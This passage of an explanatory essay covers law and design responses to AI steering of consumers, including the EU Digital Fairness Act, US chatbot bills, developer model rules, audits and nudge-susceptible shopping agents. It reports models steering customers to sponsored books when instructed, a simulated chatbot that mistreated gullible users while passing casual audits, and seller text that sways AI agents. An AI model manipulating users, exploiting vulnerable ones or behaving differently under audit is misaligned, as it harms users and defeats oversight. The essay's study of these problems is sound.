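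Under Article 38, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Users can then switch to a feed that ignores what the company has learned about them, which answers the complaint that they can't avoid the steering without leaving the service. But the law lets the company make the profiled version the default, and many people keep the default, as they did in the American pension plan. A feed without profiling can also steer people, though only with ordinary nudges.

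### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, announced a proposal for a broader law on 11 November 2026 in *Commission strengthens consumer protection laws, making them fit for the digital age* (2026). Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, has taken a position on it yet. If adopted, the law would apply twelve months after it entered into force.

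The Digital Fairness Act would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. It would also cover ordinary shops, despite its name, which Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) call a misnomer in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles the Digital Services Act's, but the ban would cover every trader with an online interface, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Unlike the AI Act, it would not require significant harm. The bookseller with secret instructions might well break the ban, though a court would have to decide whether a chatbot's statements count as part of an interface.

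The proposal also lists ten deceptive designs that would be illegal in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the list in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* and mentions its bans on fake notifications, needlessly complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The ban on repeated attempts matters most for hyper-nudging, because persistence can wear down someone who finds each prompt easy to refuse.

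Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies told the Commission that existing law deals with these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. They are partly right, since EU consumer law bans shops from secretly selling positions in their search results, for instance. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive design but replies that it has spread anyway, because regulators have had to prove unfairness through a complicated legal assessment each time. A list of banned designs saves them that work. The proposal would also let the Commission itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain infringements that affect many member states.

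Two further provisions close gaps that hyper-nudging could exploit. Sibony and colleagues point out that continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision. A law that covered only purchases would miss a video feed that never sells its viewers anything. They also welcome the recognition that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, as well as their age or disability. But the circumstance has to be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Bereavement might qualify, but being tired and lonely at midnight probably would not, even though a learning system could detect that kind of pattern.

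The proposal would ban advertisers from using profiling to target anyone they know with reasonable certainty to be a minor, and from targeting anyone through profiling that uses especially sensitive data such as health records. It leaves out a wider ban on personalised advertisements that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, which the Commission had preferred in its own impact assessment.

### An off switch or an on switch?

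The sharpest dispute is over features that keep people using a service. Fernandes and Palumbo write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, another recent proposal, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for using an app every day, and some interactions with AI. It mostly requires companies to let users turn these features off.

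The Commission considered having companies switch off addictive features by default for everyone, but decided against it, partly because it worried about disrupting business models and people's experience of the services. Domínguez de Olazábal finds this hard to accept and expects a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal so tedious that people came to blame the privacy law. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to stay off until a user chose them. Because this figure covers only people who already supported action, it is weak evidence of public opinion.

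The evidence on defaults supports Domínguez de Olazábal. If people must find a setting to turn a feature off, most of them will keep it, including many who would rather not have it. But if everything is off by default, the many people who like autoplay will have to go looking for it. A company could instead ask each new user once, with neither answer preselected, as Illinois does with organ donation, and users could answer with one click. The proposal's ban on designs that undermine compliance might stop companies from asking again every week.

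The DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) had made a more ambitious proposal in May, to ban design that structurally subjects users to a provider's commercial interests at the expense of their autonomy. This comes closest to the part of the autonomy argument that survived criticism, since it depends on whose goal the system serves. But it would be difficult to enforce, because a judge would have to decide when a customer has lost autonomy, and philosophers have not agreed on that. A list of ten banned tricks is cruder, but designers can see from it what to avoid.

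### Chatbot laws in American states

American states have concentrated on emotional harm from chatbots. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts almost 100 bills on chatbots in more than 30 states in 2026. Sixteen states had passed one by the end of July. Most of these laws aim to prevent problems such as self-harm, delusions and dependence, and ten include rules specifically for minors. They do little to restrict a bookseller that steers adults towards sponsored novels.

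JCOTS studied two bills that Virginia's legislature had considered, and recommends that the legislature try again. Its reasoning also applies beyond chatbots. It advises legislators to target design features instead of content, and names flattery, human-like design, techniques that prolong conversations and weak ways of ending them. A regulator doesn't have to judge what an app said in many private chats to check whether it makes leaving difficult. JCOTS also found no useful distinction between "companion" chatbots and general ones, because people seek comfort from both.

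JCOTS admits that there is little evidence yet that any of these features causes harm across the population, but it recommends acting anyway and reviewing each law's effects once it is in force. It bases this on social media, where it thinks companies' voluntary commitments largely failed and legislators waited for evidence that the companies were in the best position to collect. This is a fair argument for making companies share data and for rules that are easy to reverse, but a weaker one for strict bans, which could take away something that helps lonely people if the guess about harm is wrong.

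### Rules that developers write for their models

Developers also publish their own rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec tell the model not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, restricts the model to legitimate ways of influencing people, such as evidence and sound argument. It treats an influence that the model would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. It also tells the model not to encourage people to rely on it in ways they would not endorse on reflection. Businesses that build products on Claude, Anthropic's model, may restrict and adjust what it does, but may not make it work against its users. OpenAI shows ads in ChatGPT, while Anthropic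 announced in February 2026 that Claude would not carry them.

Rules like these address the control a company has over its users, and they could protect more people than any label if models followed them. The book experiment and Li's test of slanted questions were not designed to test the developers' rules, but in both, models that had been neutral began to steer customers once directly instructed to, and the rules did not visibly protect anyone.

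A developer could train its models to refuse such instructions, but some selling is legitimate, and a model can't always detect whether the customer knows who she is talking to. The developer can also change its rules at any time. Publishing the rules still helps, because outsiders can compare them with what the models do and complain about any differences.

### Asking instead of recommending

Some writers would redesign the help that AI gives people. Koralus worries that recommendations will turn into an "autocomplete for life", in which people's priorities come less and less from themselves. But he doesn't think people can just refuse the help, because they face a growing number of choices and those who use AI will outcompete those who don't. He therefore wants AI to ask people questions that also help them manage this complexity.

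Practice is one reason to think this could work. Koralus cites research on the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once one owns it. The effect shrinks as people gain experience of trading. If experience also weakens other effects of how choices are presented, people who make their own choices with some help may become harder to steer. They would not get this practice by always taking the first suggestion.

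Questions can also be biased, as Li's headphones example showed. A company could advertise a chatbot that only asks questions and still choose questions that favour a sponsor. The design works only if the questions cover the points on which the options really differ.

Questions also take effort, and how much effort is worthwhile depends on the stakes, so one rule for all choices would be a mistake. In a hypothetical example, an assistant that recommends immediately finds the best option 70% of the time, and two minutes of questions would raise that to 80%. If the best detergent is worth $2 more to a customer than the next one, the questions gain her 20 cents on average, which is little for two minutes of her time. If the best mortgage is worth $3,000 more, they gain her $300 on average.

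Some people would also choose worse if an assistant left the judgment to them. In one of the Pakistani trials, for example, doctors using a language model did worse than the model alone. A person who asks which of two medicines is safe to take with alcohol needs an answer, and a Socratic dialogue might harm her. An assistant could let people say whether they want questions or a recommendation, and ask questions first only when the decision is important and depends on their own values.

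### Showing alternatives and setting goals

A more modest change is to recommend one product but treat the alternatives fairly. The persuasive bookseller talked down the other titles. A shop could instead require its chatbot to describe each book at similar length and mention at least one drawback of each. Customers would have more to read, and the rule can be silly when one product is better in every respect. But it helps customers compare the books, and outsiders can check whether the shop follows it.

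Letting people set the system's goal would answer the complaint that it serves someone else's. Users already do this with satellite navigation. Setting weights for a news feed takes more work, and users have to guess what each weight does, but with a chatbot they can state a goal in ordinary words, such as "I want to read more history and stop watching videos by eleven". For the setting to work, the company has to train or instruct its system to pursue that goal even when doing so reduces time on the site. Designers can also penalise a system for shifting people's preferences, although the penalty applies to welcome and unwelcome changes alike.

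Goals that people set for themselves also have drawbacks. Most users won't set any, and some will resent a goal within days of setting it. The company must then decide whether to hold a user to her earlier goal or follow what she wants now. A sensible compromise would be to remind her of the goal and let her change it with a little effort.

### Checking the system from outside

Even when the rules are good, customers can't tell whether a company follows them. An independent auditor could, and *An Audit Framework* tries to lay the groundwork for such audits in games and social media for children. It also explains why they are difficult. An auditor can ask the designer of an ordinary nudge what it is for, but a learning system's nudges may have no designer. Each user also sees something different, so it is hard to define normal behaviour, and there may be too little data about any one case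 to notice a problem.

Under the framework, companies should assess the remaining risks and have ways to contain harm they did not foresee, but it sets no standard for how well they must do this to pass. Its stated aim that a system with nudges should stay morally neutral is also of limited use to auditors, because there is no neutral feed to compare a real one with.

Comparing two versions of the same system is more practical. Suppose an auditor sends a simulated customer to a shop's chatbot twice with the same request, and changes only which product is sponsored. If the recommendation follows the sponsorship, the payment has influenced it. The auditor can run this test without knowing which product is better or how the model works, but she needs the company's cooperation because an outsider can't change which product is sponsored.

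Steering that affects only a few people is harder to catch. In one simulation, a chatbot learned to mistreat the 2% of users who were gullible while it behaved well with the rest. If an auditor tries the system with 50 randomly chosen users, the chance that none of them belongs to that 2% is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

so she misses the problem entirely more than a third of the time. She would need about 150 users to have a 95% chance of including even one of them, and about 3,000 if the system singled out one user in a thousand. She could do better by deliberately testing users who seem vulnerable, provided she guesses correctly what the system treats as a weakness. Audits also have to be repeated, because a system that passes in March may have learned something new by May. JCOTS notes that commercial chatbots currently have no independent, verifiable safety testing, so even a rough audit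 would be an improvement.

### Sending an agent to choose

A person could also avoid the shop's nudges by having an *AI agent* shop for her. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task for someone, in this case by visiting websites, comparing products and buying one. It doesn't get tired, and it might ignore a preselected box. If so, the shop's steering would no longer change what she gets.

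The first evidence is not encouraging. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 3,600 agents in a simulated online grocery store that earlier researchers had used to test people. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each chose between two products in each of six categories. The shop preselected one product for a third of the agents, presented one as having the highest customer satisfaction for another third, and did neither for the rest. The researchers varied which product the shop favoured, so an agent that ignored the nudge would choose the favoured product half the time. Half the agents reasoned at length before acting.

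| What the shop did | Favoured product chosen, without reasoning | Favoured product chosen, with extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 50% | about 50% |
| Selected it in advance | 92% | 86% |
| Said it had the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

These effects are larger than those in the original experiment with people. On average, reasoning made the agents somewhat less likely to keep a default and slightly more likely to follow other customers, but the models differed widely. With reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default only 48% of the time, down from 84%, so the default no longer affected it. Reasoning made GPT-5.4-mini more likely to follow customer satisfaction, from 91% to 99%. Newer models have since replaced some of these, and these figures may not apply to them.

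The experiment is less damning than it looks, because the agents had only the nudges to base their choices on. They were told to buy missing items for a meal with friends and to select their "preferred product" in each category, but they had no information about the person's tastes or budget. It is sensible for an agent with no information about its user's taste in pasta to buy the brand that the shop says other customers like best, though it may be wrong to trust the shop. Researchers would learn more by giving agents a clear preference and testing whether a nudge can make them act against it.

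Sellers may already be adapting to agents. Frey and Ethayarajh use the term *mecha-nudge* for a change in how options are presented that influences AI agents without making the choice materially harder for people. To find such changes, they measured how much the text of a product listing helps a model predict whether an AI agent would select the product:

$$I(X \to Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $Y$ is the agent's decision and $X$ is the listing. $H(Y)$ is the model's uncertainty about the decision without the listing, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is its uncertainty with it. The difference is the information in the listing that the model can use.

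The researchers applied this to more than six million listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. Listings from after ChatGPT's release contained 0.143 bits more of this information than earlier ones, over 40% of the largest possible increase. When the researchers tested people on the same listings, they found little or no change. Products whose listings contained more of the information also collected more reviews, a rough measure of sales, but only after ChatGPT's release.

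This result doesn't show that sellers tried to influence agents. Some may have copied the style of successful listings, and the measure can also rise when a listing makes the agent's rejection, rather than its selection, easier to predict. The agent's decisions also came from a single small model that stood in for ChatGPT. But the result does suggest a problem for anyone who relies on an agent. If a phrase in a listing sways the agent but not the user, the user can look at the same page afterwards and find nothing wrong with it.

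Delegation could even make steering more reliable. Because people differ, a trick usually works on only some shoppers. But if millions of shoppers use the same agent, a seller who finds a phrase that sways it can steer nearly all of those shoppers at once.

An agent that shops for a consumer may also favor the company that provides it. Amazon's shopping assistant can place orders with Amazon, so it may not be the best source for a customer who wants to know whether another shop is cheaper. The proposed Digital Fairness Act includes rules on agents that act for consumers, but Sibony and colleagues leave open whether these rules would protect people well.

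A person can reduce these risks by giving her agent specific instructions, such as a price limit and the features she cares about, and by choosing an agent whose maker earns nothing from what she buys. She could also ask the agent for a second opinion instead of letting it decide. It might point out that a shop's chatbot praised one product at length but mentioned only the faults of the others, much as the traffic-light ratings flagged doubtful advice for doctors. She would still have to make the choice herself, which takes some work, but a seller would have to mislead both her and the agent.
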